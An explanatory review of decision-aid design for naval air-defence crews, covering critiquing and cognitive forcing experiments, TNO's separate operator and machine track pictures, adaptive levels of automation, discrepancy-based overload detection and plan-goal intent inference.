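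Critiquing also starts from the operator's work, but the software does not present a full answer. It checks the operator's partial or finished judgment against whatever knowledge it has and comments only if it finds a fault. Had someone on the Vincennes entered "descending", a critic could have pointed out that the recorded altitude had been rising for a minute, without assessing whether the aircraft was a fighter. Because a critic can work with such limited knowledge, it suits tasks like judging intent, which nobody knows how to compute in full. Its weakness is that it stays silent both when it has checked the judgment and found no fault and when it lacks the knowledge to check it, and an operator under pressure may take either silence as approval.

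With delayed advice, the console waits for a fixed time before it displays the machine's answer, to give the operator time to think. With advice on request, the answer stays hidden until the operator presses a button. Both designs are simple to build and need no typing. But neither records what the operator thought before seeing the answer, so the software can't compare that assessment with its own, and an investigator couldn't later establish whether the operator had formed an opinion. This is a serious drawback in an aid meant to keep the two assessments separate, even if the designs work equally well in other respects.

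### Early experiments with pilots and blood bank technologists

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which a flight had bad weather ahead, and asked what the aircraft should do. Ten pilots sketched their own detours on a map, and the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a detour as soon as each case began.

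In one of the four cases, the researchers chose weather that made the computer's proposal a poor one. The computer treated the forecast as certain and routed the flight between two severe thunderstorm cells that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who were shown the proposal immediately chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who sketched their own. The difference between four and one is in the expected direction, but with groups of ten, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

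The statistical evidence is stronger in another case, where the computer's route was reasonable but passed fairly close to a storm. Nine of ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes chose it, compared with two of ten sketchers. Six sketchers stayed farther from the storm. To draw the next leg, they had to zoom in on one navigation point, where they could see how near the storm was, and some wondered aloud what would happen if it moved. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and decided it was fine.

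When the computer's proposal was poor, nine of the ten pilots who saw it at once also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either other group, so laziness does not explain the results. The early proposal had become a default, which the pilots examined less strictly than the alternatives. Several drew a western route, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third, rejected it for that reason and went back to the computer's route. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

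Sketching alone also sometimes led to poor routes. In a case where the best detour lay to the north, four of the ten pilots who sketched alone went south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three had never looked at the wind display. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes went north. In the case with the poor proposal, one pilot who sketched alone went around the whole storm and used 24% more fuel than he or she would have on the better western route.

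The experiment is evidence that an early suggestion can narrow what people examine. None of these designs took a pilot's route first and then displayed the computer's, so the experiment did not test whether that order would, as hoped, have combined the sketchers' caution with the computer's fuel economy.

The same Ohio State group tested critiquing on medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood, a task that requires many small inferences and can go wrong in several ways. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, online since 2020) reports a pilot study with 32 technologists that compared two roles for the same kind of software. One version completed parts of the analysis on request. The other monitored the technologist's own analysis and commented on mistakes. The technologists who could hand over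 parts of the work made 29% more errors than those who received critiques.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, then compared a critiquing system with no decision support. Over four cases, the technologists who used the system misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). The comparison in the pilot study is the most relevant to a tactical aid, though, because a navy choosing a design is choosing between forms of advice.

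Software can also critique blood analysis more easily than air defence, because the rules of blood analysis are well established and the software can often recognise a faulty step. A critic on a warship could assess altitude, speed or whether a track is inside an air lane just as reliably, but it would be much less reliable in assessing what a pilot intends.

### Cognitive forcing

Later researchers called such procedures cognitive forcing functions, meaning anything that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the rule of naming an alternative diagnosis serve the same purpose.

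The most direct comparison of procedures is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment whose analysis included 199 participants. For each photographed meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its stated confidence. Others worked under a forcing procedure, in which they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

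When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time under a forcing procedure. The share of correct answers on these questions was 8% without forcing and 27% with it. People who had no AI got 49% right, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot. Participants' own wrong answers were about as common with forcing as without it, so the procedures seem to have worked by replacing blind acceptance with correct answers.

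Over all questions, though, the forcing procedures brought no gain: participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered the share of right answers on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. With forcing, people were better at rejecting bad advice but somewhat worse at accepting good advice. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and shooting down an airliner does more harm than taking a second look at a fighter.

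The experiment found no significant difference between answering first, waiting and clicking. On this evidence, a designer who wants only to reduce copying could use a simple delay. The stronger reason to ask for an answer first is the record it creates.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews earlier work, concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly with participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. *To Trust or to Think* similarly found that most of the benefit went to people who scored high. Naval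 operators are not selected for this trait, so forcing may do little for some of them. They would also go through the procedure dozens of times in a watch, and evidence from one-off decisions may not hold once the procedure has become routine.

Other research from 2026 has mixed results on timing. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians working on written cases scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect differences under about 10 points. Clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, and that difference was significant.

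This result counts against having operators commit first, at least where the machine is more accurate. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the clinicians without it, so giving its answers more weight would tend to raise their scores. Software that identifies aircraft or infers intent may have no such advantage over an experienced officer. The trial also did not isolate the effect of answer order, because when the AI went second, it had the clinician's diagnoses and could repeat them.

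*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies, including one in which people received AI help on a reasoning task in stages. Seeing the AI's prediction improved their accuracy. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. This is a reason to record the operator's confidence both before and after the advice appears.

### Holding on to a first error

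Writing down an answer may make a person defend it. The air defence officers Liebhaber and Feher studied often explained away conflicting data even when they had not entered an assessment on a console. If typing "F-14" makes an operator less willing to revise that identification, recording the operator's judgment first could entrench the errors it is meant to expose.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which studies how an AI adviser's style affects decisions, notes earlier findings that people often discount advice more heavily the further it lies from their first judgment. This is a problem because the largest discrepancies are often the most important. In a further experiment, clinicians who had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague.

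However, people do move. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists for an assessment and then for another with AI advice, and measured how far they shifted:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.51, so someone who first said 20 and then saw advice of 40 would typically finish near 30. These experts still took advice after committing to an answer. They moved further towards the AI's answer under time pressure, when they were at risk of taking too much of its advice.

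An average of 0.51 is less reassuring for identities than for quantities, because an estimate can move halfway but a crew cannot treat a track as half hostile. If operators gave way in a random half of their disagreements with the machine, their error rate in the worked example would be 12.5%, higher than if they had copied it. The result therefore depends on which disagreements they give way in. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who had answered first did better than chance at choosing when to give way. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

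Breast cancer screening avoids asking readers to judge their own answers. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two radiologists typically read the images independently and disagreements go to arbitration, although programmes vary widely in how they arbitrate and in what they let the readers see. A ship could use a similar arrangement for its most serious discrepancies. Crowe proposed that a senior air-defence officer confirm or reject late reports. This officer would serve as an arbiter if he or she looked at the evidence before hearing who believed what. The captain's adviser on the Vincennes held roughly that position and simply accepted the report.

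Designers can also make a first answer easier to abandon. An operator who has entered "fighter, low confidence" has less to defend than one who has entered "F-14". The console can let the operator change an entry with one button, without giving a reason, and keep the original in the log.

### Dislike and workarounds

People tend to prefer designs that require less thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated the systems with forcing procedures as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also describes stricter procedures as more frustrating, and warns that too much disruption can add mental load and reduce performance.

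The dislike of forcing is not overwhelming. In *To Trust or to Think*, the difference in stated preference between forcing and immediate advice was small and not statistically significant, and 98% of the clinicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues enjoyed working with the system. However, those clinicians had about eleven minutes per case and did not face the time pressure of an aircraft approaching at 360 knots.

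A navy can order operators to use a procedure they dislike, but it has more difficulty making them use it honestly. If the console reveals the machine's answer only after an entry, the quickest way to see it is to enter "unknown" for everything. The log would then look complete but contain no real judgments. Supervisors could look for this by checking how often each operator enters "unknown" and how soon after opening the track. They would also have to accept "unknown" as a proper answer when the evidence is thin. Otherwise operators will enter guesses, which are worse because they look like independent opinions.

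Asking operators for fewer entries would probably help more than enforcing the procedure. They do not need to reassess an airliner that has kept to its airway for 20 minutes. The procedure is worth the annoyance for tracks where a wrong identity could lead to a wrong engagement or a failure to engage when necessary.

### Time, and when a warning must come first

Experiments differ on how much time people add by answering before they see the machine's judgment. The clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. The experiment with provisional answers found no increase in time. But *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under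 Time Pressure* (2023) found that participants who were short of time were significantly faster when they saw the advice before making their own decision than when they saw it after, often with equal accuracy. Its time pressure makes it the closest of these experiments to conditions in a command centre.

Asking for the operator's judgment first may add little work, since operators have to identify tracks anyway and can record the result with a button. Reviewing disagreements takes longer. With 30 tracks and the 22% disagreement rate from the worked example, there will be 6.6 disagreements on average. At 20 seconds each, they take 132 seconds, during which an aircraft flying 6 miles a minute covers 13 miles. This review gives the crew a second look at about four of the operator's errors and two or three of the machine's, and only 0.45 errors go unflagged on average. If the operator copied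 the machine, the crew would spend no time on disagreements, but three errors would go unflagged.

When the operator and the machine are both wrong on 8% of tracks, the same 30 tracks produce 2.7 disagreements, which take only 54 seconds, but 2.4 errors now go unflagged. Disagreements can be rare because both assessments are good or because both are wrong together, so a navy that judges an aid by how seldom it interrupts the crew could end up rewarding shared errors.

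The 132 seconds would use up most of the two and a half minutes that a captain had in the example based on the Vincennes, but they need not all fall on one person at once. Tracks appear over a longer period, several operators share them, and software that compares stored pictures can rank the discrepancies by urgency. For example, a disagreement about a distant aircraft flying away can wait, perhaps indefinitely.

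For some tracks, there is no time to hold the machine's assessment back. The limit is the point at which

time left < time to judge + time to resolve a disagreement + time to act

If entering a judgment takes 10 seconds, resolving a disagreement takes 20, and the missiles take 38 seconds to reach the aircraft after the key is turned, as they did on the Vincennes, the total is 68 seconds. If the defence must take effect by 10 miles, as in the earlier example, the machine's warning should come before the operator's judgment once an aircraft flying 6 miles a minute is within about 17 miles, or one flying 12 miles a minute is within about 24. If the crew must also send three radio warnings of 30 seconds each, the distances grow to about 26 and 42 miles. For the faster aircraft, that is nearly the range at which the Vincennes first detected Flight 655, so the operator could commit to a judgment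 first only during the first few miles of its approach.

The aid must also give its warning before asking for the operator's judgment if the operator has not noticed the track, however far away it is. Waiting for a judgment the operator is not forming would repeat the failure on the Stark, whose crew did not recognise the threat in time.

A warning given before the operator has judged the track can leave out the machine's conclusion. "Track 4131, closing, no radio reply, 90 seconds" directs the operator's attention using only measured facts, while "Track 4131, hostile" includes the conclusion. The case for leaving it out weakens as the available time shrinks, and a crew facing an incoming missile needs the conclusion at once. Even without a conclusion, the warning shows the operator that the software rated the track as important, so the operator's judgment is no longer fully independent.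 The software should record that the warning came first, so that nobody later treats the two assessments as independent and multiplies the operator's factor of 4 by the machine's 6.

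## Storing two pictures and comparing them

If a combat management system stores only one identity label for each track, the software overwrites the operator's judgment whenever it writes a new label. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, avoided this in a design for naval command centres by storing the operator's and the machine's assessments separately. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) likens the machine to a "virtual team member" that continuously builds its own view of the situation. De Greef and Arciszewski explain the mechanism and report two experiments on it.

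### Two entries for every track

The operator and the machine work on every track at the same time:

1. The sensors produce a new track. The operator's data space lists its identity as "pending", which means that the operator has not had time to look at it.
2. The software works out the track's type, identity and threat, and writes them to its own data space. It does this whether or not the operator is dealing with the track.
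3. The operator judges the track and enters an identity in the operator's data space.
4. The software compares the two entries and looks for significant differences.
5. The level of automation determines which entry the rest of the system acts on.

The operator can classify a track as friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspect, hostile or unknown. Recording "unknown" separately from "pending", instead of leaving both blank, is useful because many pending tracks suggest that the operator is short of time, whereas many unknown tracks suggest that the sensors have supplied too little data.

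The designers divide the work by track as well as by task, because they found it difficult to divide by task alone. The machine can take over identifying the fishing boats, for instance, while the operator continues to identify the aircraft. The system moves more tracks to the machine when the operator is busy and moves them back when things are quieter.

### The four levels

| Level | What the machine does | Whose entry governs | If the operator does nothing |
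|---|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Computes its view and displays it on request | The operator's | The operator's entry stands, with no warning of a discrepancy |
| CONSENT | Also signals discrepancies | The operator's | The operator's entry stands, and the signal stays open |
| VETO | Acts on its own view and alerts the operator | The machine's, unless the operator intervenes | The machine's action stands |
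| SYSTEM | Acts on its own view alone | The machine's | The machine's action stands |

The system follows the operator's entry up to and including the CONSENT level. The name CONSENT is a little misleading, since it suggests a machine that asks permission before acting, but at this level the software only points out where the pictures differ. At VETO and SYSTEM, the operator's entry may still be stored, but the system does not act on it. An investigator reading the log afterwards would therefore need the level of automation at each moment as well as the two entries.

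Arciszewski and his co-authors limit how far the level of automation can move through "working agreements", in which users set lower and upper bounds in advance. A captain might let the machine identify merchant ships at any level, but not let it go above CONSENT when deciding that a track is hostile. The agreements are meant to stop the machine from taking over responsibility that the crew did not intend to give it. Neef, van Maanen and colleagues, also largely from TNO, proposed a similar "collaborative agreement" between an operator and software agents.

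### Five tracks, two discrepancies

Suppose it is 10:10 and a frigate's system holds five tracks. The table also shows what is true of each track, which nobody on board can see, and what the machine's view was when the operator made each entry.

| Track | Operator's entry | Machine's view at that time | Machine's view at 10:10 | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral, 10:05 | Neutral | Neutral | An airliner |
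| 2 | Friendly, 10:01 | Friendly | Friendly | An allied frigate |
| 3 | Neutral, 10:02 | Neutral | Suspect | An attacking aircraft that left its air lane at 10:08 |
| 4 | Neutral, 10:07 | Suspect | Suspect | A fishing boat |
| 5 | Neutral, 10:04 | Neutral | Neutral | A smuggler broadcasting a merchant ship's identity |

The comparison shows discrepancies on tracks 3 and 4. On track 3, the operator's entry is out of date. On track 4, the operator is better informed, because the ship's helicopter crew has flown over the boat and reported nets in the water. The software has only the radar track of a vessel that has stopped outside the shipping lane with its transponder off.

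At ADVICE, the operator learns of either discrepancy only by asking for the machine's view, and an operator who has already decided that track 3 is an airliner has no reason to ask. At CONSENT, the console signals both discrepancies. At VETO, the machine treats both tracks as suspect and alerts the operator. This corrects the error on track 3 but introduces one on track 4, which the operator has to reverse. At SYSTEM, the machine introduces the same error on track 4, and the operator may not find out. Track 5 causes no signal at any level.

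De Greef and Arciszewski write that a significant difference between the two pictures usually means that new information has arrived and the operator's view has "grown stale". That fits track 3 but not track 4. Software could tell these cases apart by storing the machine's picture at the moment of the operator's entry, as the table does. This would be an addition to the Dutch design. On track 3, the pictures agreed at 10:02 and the machine's has changed since, so the alert could read "left air lane 10:08". On track 4, the pictures already differed when the operator made the entry, so repeating the alert adds little unless new evidence arrives.

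*Are you with me?* (2026), which analyses dialogue in emergency response teams, distinguishes three kinds of discrepancy: contradictions, omissions and unsupported beliefs. A contradiction occurs when, for example, a team leader believes a wing of a building will collapse in 30 minutes while the safety officer believes it is stable for two hours. In an omission, one person lacks information that a colleague has, such as the distance from a chemical spill at which people need special gear. An unsupported belief is one that nothing confirms or contradicts.

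The two pictures contradict each other on tracks 3 and 4, but the contradiction on track 4 comes from an omission: nobody has entered the helicopter's report in a form the software can use. A pending track is an omission on the operator's side, so it needs a first look rather than a second one. If an operator's belief that a contact is unarmed is unsupported, comparing the pictures cannot test it, and someone has to go and find out whether the contact is armed.

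### Discrepancies as a sign of overload

The Dutch system also uses discrepancies to decide when the operator needs help. If their number grows and the operator reacts slowly to the signals, the software treats this as overload and transfers work to the machine. De Greef and Arciszewski call this global aiding.

They distinguish it from local aiding, which deals with one track that the operator has missed or put off. A local trigger is usually a critical range, such as the identification safety range or the minimum range inside which a weapon no longer works. An operator who isn't busy can still need local aiding, perhaps because something else has his or her attention.

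Other measures of overload have drawbacks. An overloaded operator will probably neglect a request to report overload. Laboratories often give people an artificial second task and watch their performance on it decline, but that isn't possible aboard a warship. Heart rate and similar measurements lag behind events and can indicate high effort in someone who is still performing well. Discrepancies and reaction times come from the operator's ordinary work, so collecting them requires nothing extra.

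But do they measure overload? A standard result from queueing theory helps here:

average number of open signals = rate of new signals × average time each stays open

If two signals arrive per minute and the operator deals with each in 30 seconds, one is open on average. Three are open if the operator slows to 90 seconds, or if the operator is as quick as before but the traffic becomes more confusing and six signals arrive per minute. The number of open signals alone therefore cannot show whether the operator is struggling or the traffic has become more confusing. De Greef and Arciszewski combine it with reaction times because either measure alone provides too few data, but this ambiguity is another reason to combine them.

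Reaction times don't show when an operator knows better than the machine, though. Suppose ten signals arrive, and the operator settles eight in 20 seconds each but leaves two open for ten minutes because the machine is wrong about them and there is more urgent work. The average reaction time is 136 seconds, which suggests an operator in trouble, although the median is 20 seconds. A button for "seen, keeping my entry" would close the two signals and remove them from the calculation. It would also record that the operator had considered the machine's assessment and rejected it.

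Without such a button, the system could take over from an operator who is right. Suppose there are 20 fishing boats like track 4. The helicopter has checked them all and the operator has entered them as neutral, but the machine still lists all 20 as suspect. The software finds 20 discrepancies and no prompt reactions from the operator, infers overload and takes over identification. All 20 boats are then classed as suspect. Each boat that the operator has classified correctly and the machine has not therefore strengthens the apparent case for giving the machine control.

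Working agreements can block this if their upper bound is CONSENT. Another safeguard would be to transfer only tracks the operator has not yet assessed, which would relieve a busy operator without overruling any judgment already made. De Greef and Arciszewski partly support this approach, proposing that global aiding remove the work whose loss least harms the operator's situation awareness.

Handing the work back raises a similar problem. Once the machine governs a track, a discrepancy on it no longer needs the operator's attention, so the number of open signals falls even if the operator is as tired as before. The system needs other evidence that the operator has recovered. An operator who copies every machine answer would also have no discrepancies and very fast reactions, so this measure would rate the worst way of using the aid as perfect performance.

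### What the Dutch experiments measured

As well as discrepancies, the designers use an estimate of how demanding the situation is, based on the number of tracks and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile. Their first experiment tested this estimate. Eighteen university students monitored a simplified naval console, classified and identified every track within 38 nautical miles, and engaged any that dived at the ship. Each student did three scenarios and rated their workload from 1 to 5 every 100 seconds.

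| Scenario | Tracks | Tracks with hostile behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 9 | 1 |
| Normal load | 19 | 7 |
| Overload | 34 | 16 |

Ratings rose significantly at each step. This supports using track counts to estimate how busy an operator will feel, but the number of tracks and the share that were hostile rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't test whether discrepancies indicate workload.

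For the second experiment, TNO recruited four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. Each worked alone at a four-screen console connected to a simulated ship, with a helicopter they could send to investigate contacts. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes. Two involved fairly traditional air and surface warfare, and two involved smuggling, with the possibility of a terrorist attack. Participants performed clearly better in the adaptive mode, which relied mainly on performance measures to trigger transfers of work, than without adaptation. Their ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the two modes.

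De Greef and Arciszewski then used the runs without adaptation to study what discrepancies predicted. The smuggling scenarios had a larger share of ambiguous tracks in both the operators' pictures and the machine's. They also produced more pending tracks, slower reactions and more discrepancy signals. Most of the difference in signals fell in the first three of 16 time slots, when the difference in ambiguous tracks was also largest. So discrepancies closely followed the difficulty of the situation over time.

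The discrepancies did not vary with how busy the participants felt. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of scenario (p = 0.31), although earlier TNO work had suggested that ratings rise and fall with the density of signals. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their effort at a comfortable level by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other contacts unidentified. One participant said his rating should have been five much of the time because he had not finished the work. If they are right, discrepancies reveal a problem that does not show up in self-ratings.

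The data would also fit if ambiguous tracks cause disagreement whether or not the operator is coping. In the smuggling scenarios, both the machine and the operators classed more tracks as unknown, but only the machine classed more as suspect. Some of the additional signals may therefore have come from vessels that the machine classed as suspect and experienced officers did not. The experimenters had written the scenarios, so they could have checked which picture was correct, but the chapter compares the pictures only with each other. The rise in pending tracks is better evidence of overload than the rise in signals, because it does not depend on whether the machine was right.

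Warfare officers had more signals per unit of time than their assistants, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. The navy trains assistants to build a complete picture and officers to deal with the difficult cases. De Greef and Arciszewski suggest that the officers left the easy contacts for an assistant, though none was present in this experiment. With a threshold based on assistants, the machine might classify an officer's sensible priorities as overload, though the consequences would be mild if it then took over only the easy contacts. The finding is shaky because it compares only four officers with four assistants, and the statistical test appears to treat successive time slots from the same person as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

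*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reported a fuller evaluation with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment. It found an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated "asymmetrical" scenarios, and no negative side effects. The number of participants and the set-up match the second experiment so closely that this is probably the same trial rather than a replication. Eight people are too few to rule out rare or moderate side effects, such as a small loss of awareness of the tracks the machine handles.

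The 60% measures the benefit of adaptation, not of keeping two pictures. Participants also received discrepancy signals in the runs without adaptation, so both conditions had separate data spaces. To measure what the second data space contributes, an experiment would have to compare two data spaces with a single shared record, and count the wrong identities the crew corrected and the right ones it abandoned.

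### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Old entries

Software can recompute its assessment of a track every few seconds, while an operator may not return to the track for 20 minutes. Comparing the two pictures reveals an old operator entry only if the machine's assessment changes. If both pictures still list the contact as "neutral", the console shows agreement, but the operator may have made that entry before the contact turned towards the ship. The system can at least show the age of each entry and prompt the operator to reassess the track when the course, height or transponder reply the operator relied on has changed, even if the machine's assessment has not.

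#### Alerts and thresholds

De Greef and Arciszewski have the software signal only "significant" differences between the two pictures, so someone has to define significance. One sensible test is whether the crew would act differently, which is almost always true for "neutral" against "hostile" but rarely for "neutral" against "assumed friendly". Tracks close to a boundary can also trigger repeated alerts. For example, an aircraft flying along the edge of an air lane may switch between neutral and suspect every minute. Requiring more evidence to raise an alert than to keep it open would prevent most of these repeats.

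The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a design in which a human and an automated system work in parallel while a separate process monitors the human. When the automation can no longer cope alone, it uses what it has learned about the human's situation to choose when to present information. A naval system could hold back an alert about a distant boat while the operator deals with a missile.

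The overload trigger needs its own threshold, and here the scarcity of data becomes a real difficulty. Suppose that an operator who is coping receives four new signals every five minutes on average, and that an overloaded one receives seven. If signals arrive at random, the numbers vary a lot from one period to the next:

| Transfer work at | Overloaded periods caught | False transfers in an eight-hour watch |
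|---|---|---|
| 7 or more signals | 55% | 11 |
| 10 or more signals | 17% | 1 |

With the lower threshold, the machine takes work from an operator who is coping more than once an hour. With the higher one, it misses most periods of overload. Longer counting periods give more reliable numbers, but an air attack may be over before a 20-minute count is complete. The threshold should also account for traffic. Suppose the operator is right about 85% of tracks and the machine about 90%, with independent errors. The pictures then differ on 22% of tracks. On average, 9 tracks produce two discrepancies and 34 produce seven or eight, even if the operator is working equally well in both cases.

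#### The work of entering a view

Making a first entry adds little work, but keeping entries current takes much more. If an update takes five seconds and the operator refreshes 34 tracks every five minutes, the entries alone take 57% of the operator's time. In the model of mental load that de Greef and Arciszewski use, the limit for all tasks together is 70 to 80%, so little time would remain for looking at the contacts.

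In the Dutch design, the operator can already see the machine's view with one key press. Letting the operator also accept the machine's identity for a track with one press would save effort, but if that is quicker than entering a different answer, the operator's data space will gradually fill with copies of the machine's, and the system will still count them as a second picture. It would be better to make both actions equally quick, mark every adopted entry as adopted, and ask for updates only on tracks whose behaviour has changed.

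#### One faulty sensor behind both pictures

The operator's and the software's assessments can be stored separately and still rest on the same evidence. Track 5 produces no alert because the operator and the software both relied on the identity that the smuggler's ship broadcast. Similarly, with the false missile track over Iraq in 2003, the operator and the software would probably both have entered "ballistic missile" in their data spaces, and the comparison would have confirmed the error.

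Software could compare the sources behind the conclusions, since comparing the conclusions alone can't detect such an error. If each entry listed its evidence, the console could mark track 5 as "agreed, one source". The crew could then decide whether to send the helicopter to look at the vessel instead of relying on its broadcast. This is easy on a quiet patrol, but during an air attack there may be no other source to consult.

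### Naval designs of 2025 and 2026

TNO has continued to develop levels of automation, now for uncrewed boats sailing with a fleet. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes eight levels, from a human working without help to "mission delegation", in which the automation carries out a mission and the human cannot intervene. At level 4, "task delegation", the human and the automation both interpret the situation, but the automation's ranking of the options counts for more. The human picks a task, but if they don't do so within a set time, the automation goes ahead with its own choice.

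Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the human at this level as "in the loop". On the older Dutch scale, a machine that acts when the operator does nothing belongs under VETO, where the operator's entry no longer governs. The label "in the loop" can therefore cover both a system that acts when the operator does not respond and one that waits for a response.

Two naval experts tried interfaces for level 4 and the more autonomous level 6 in an increasingly urgent scenario, and had no clear overall preference. The designers then combined the levels in a version where the automation gathers data, labels the situation before the operator does, and gives its reasons. The operator can check unfiltered data and overrule the automation's ranking of actions. Two more experts assessed this version, and the evaluations supported using different levels for different stages of a decision. Assessments by four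 experts can reveal problems in a concept but can't establish that crews using it make fewer errors. Because the automation labels the situation first, the operator has less chance to form a separate picture than in the 2009 design.

The mixed design reserves safety-critical actions for "human-approved execution", and a navy can lock a task into this mode before a mission. But in the detailed description, such an action can proceed either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. An action could therefore go ahead because the operator was busy with another contact and did not notice it. Requiring explicit approval would prevent this, but an urgent action might then not be taken. Van Tuijn and colleagues themselves list confusion over who is in control and excessive reliance on the automation's early interpretation as disadvantages of the mixed design.

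Other TNO researchers have extended the shared record beyond tracks. In *IMMENS*, Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues display how the machine relates goals, tasks, constraints and resources, so that a crew member can notice a relationship missing from the machine's model.

A larger recent trial supports the general idea of moving work between people and software. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2025), 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, alternating between working with and without decision support. The support gave cues to switch tasks and allowed flexible division of the work. Participants balanced performance and workload better with it. Like the Dutch evaluation, the trial concerns sharing work more than comparing two judgments.

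Navies are adding software that will contribute to the machine's picture. The US Navy is to put AI vessel detection on five destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). Naval News' *Inside Naval Group's Next-Gen SETIS Combat Management System* (2026) describes a system that the French shipbuilder is developing, with AI-driven tactical decision support and upgrades at sea. Whether a detector like this adds a second assessment or replaces the crew's own depends partly on where the system stores its output. Upgrades at sea also make discrepancy counts harder to interpret, because a new software version may classify the same contacts differently. The count could then jump overnight although neither the traffic nor the operator has changed. The log should therefore record the software version beside each machine entry.

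In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick takes the position of a destroyer's second-in-command and asks whether sailors will trust the AI enough to use it, "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves", and whether it will work when the satellite link drops. Separate data spaces help when the link drops, as long as operators have kept their own entries up to date, because the crew can work from those entries if the machine's picture disappears. A crew that has left a group of tracks at SYSTEM for an hour may have no picture of them to fall back on.

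## Representing the operator's plans, goals and assumptions

To give advice that fits what an operator is trying to do, an aid needs a record of the operator's plan, the goal behind it and the assumptions it depends on. The operator can state these, or the software can infer the plan and goal from the operator's actions, a method called intent inference. Inference saves the operator the time it takes to state a plan, but it can be wrong, and the software may need to observe several actions before one plan is clearly the most likely.

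Some designs record the operator's goal with almost no extra work from the operator. *Application of Cognitive Modeling to Tactical Scene Generation* (Sheffer and Vaughan, 1999) describes a submarine prototype in which acknowledging an alert also records a goal. When the operator acknowledges a possible-collision alert, the software starts a plan that experts wrote in advance. It selects the track, draws range rings, zooms the map to include both vessels and displays the closest point of approach. It pauses before later steps until the operator is ready, so that the displays do not change faster than he or she can follow. Operators can also edit the stored plans or write new ones. However, people sometimes acknowledge an alert only to clear it, and the software then records a goal they do not have.

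### Matching actions to plans, and plans to goals

The best-known method of intent inference uses a plan-goal graph, which the American engineers William Rouse, Norman Geddes and Renwick Curry developed in the 1980s as part of a general design for operator aids. Goals and plans alternate in the graph. Each goal is linked to the plans that could achieve it, and each plan to the actions or smaller goals it requires. A very small graph for a ship facing an unknown aircraft might contain these links, all under the overall goal of protecting the ship without killing civilians:

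| Goal | Plan | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the aircraft is | Question it | Check its transponder, call it by radio |
| Find out what the aircraft is | Look at it | Send a friendly aircraft |
| Make it turn away | Warn it | Send radio warnings, illuminate it with fire-control radar |
| Stop an attack | Engage it | Illuminate it with fire-control radar, assign a missile, ask permission to fire |

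Suppose the active plan is to question the aircraft. Each time the operator does something at the console, the software works upward through the graph:

1. It checks whether the action belongs to the active plan. A radio call does, so the software marks that step as done.
2. If the action does not fit, the software looks for other plans that contain it. Sending a friendly aircraft belongs to "look at it".
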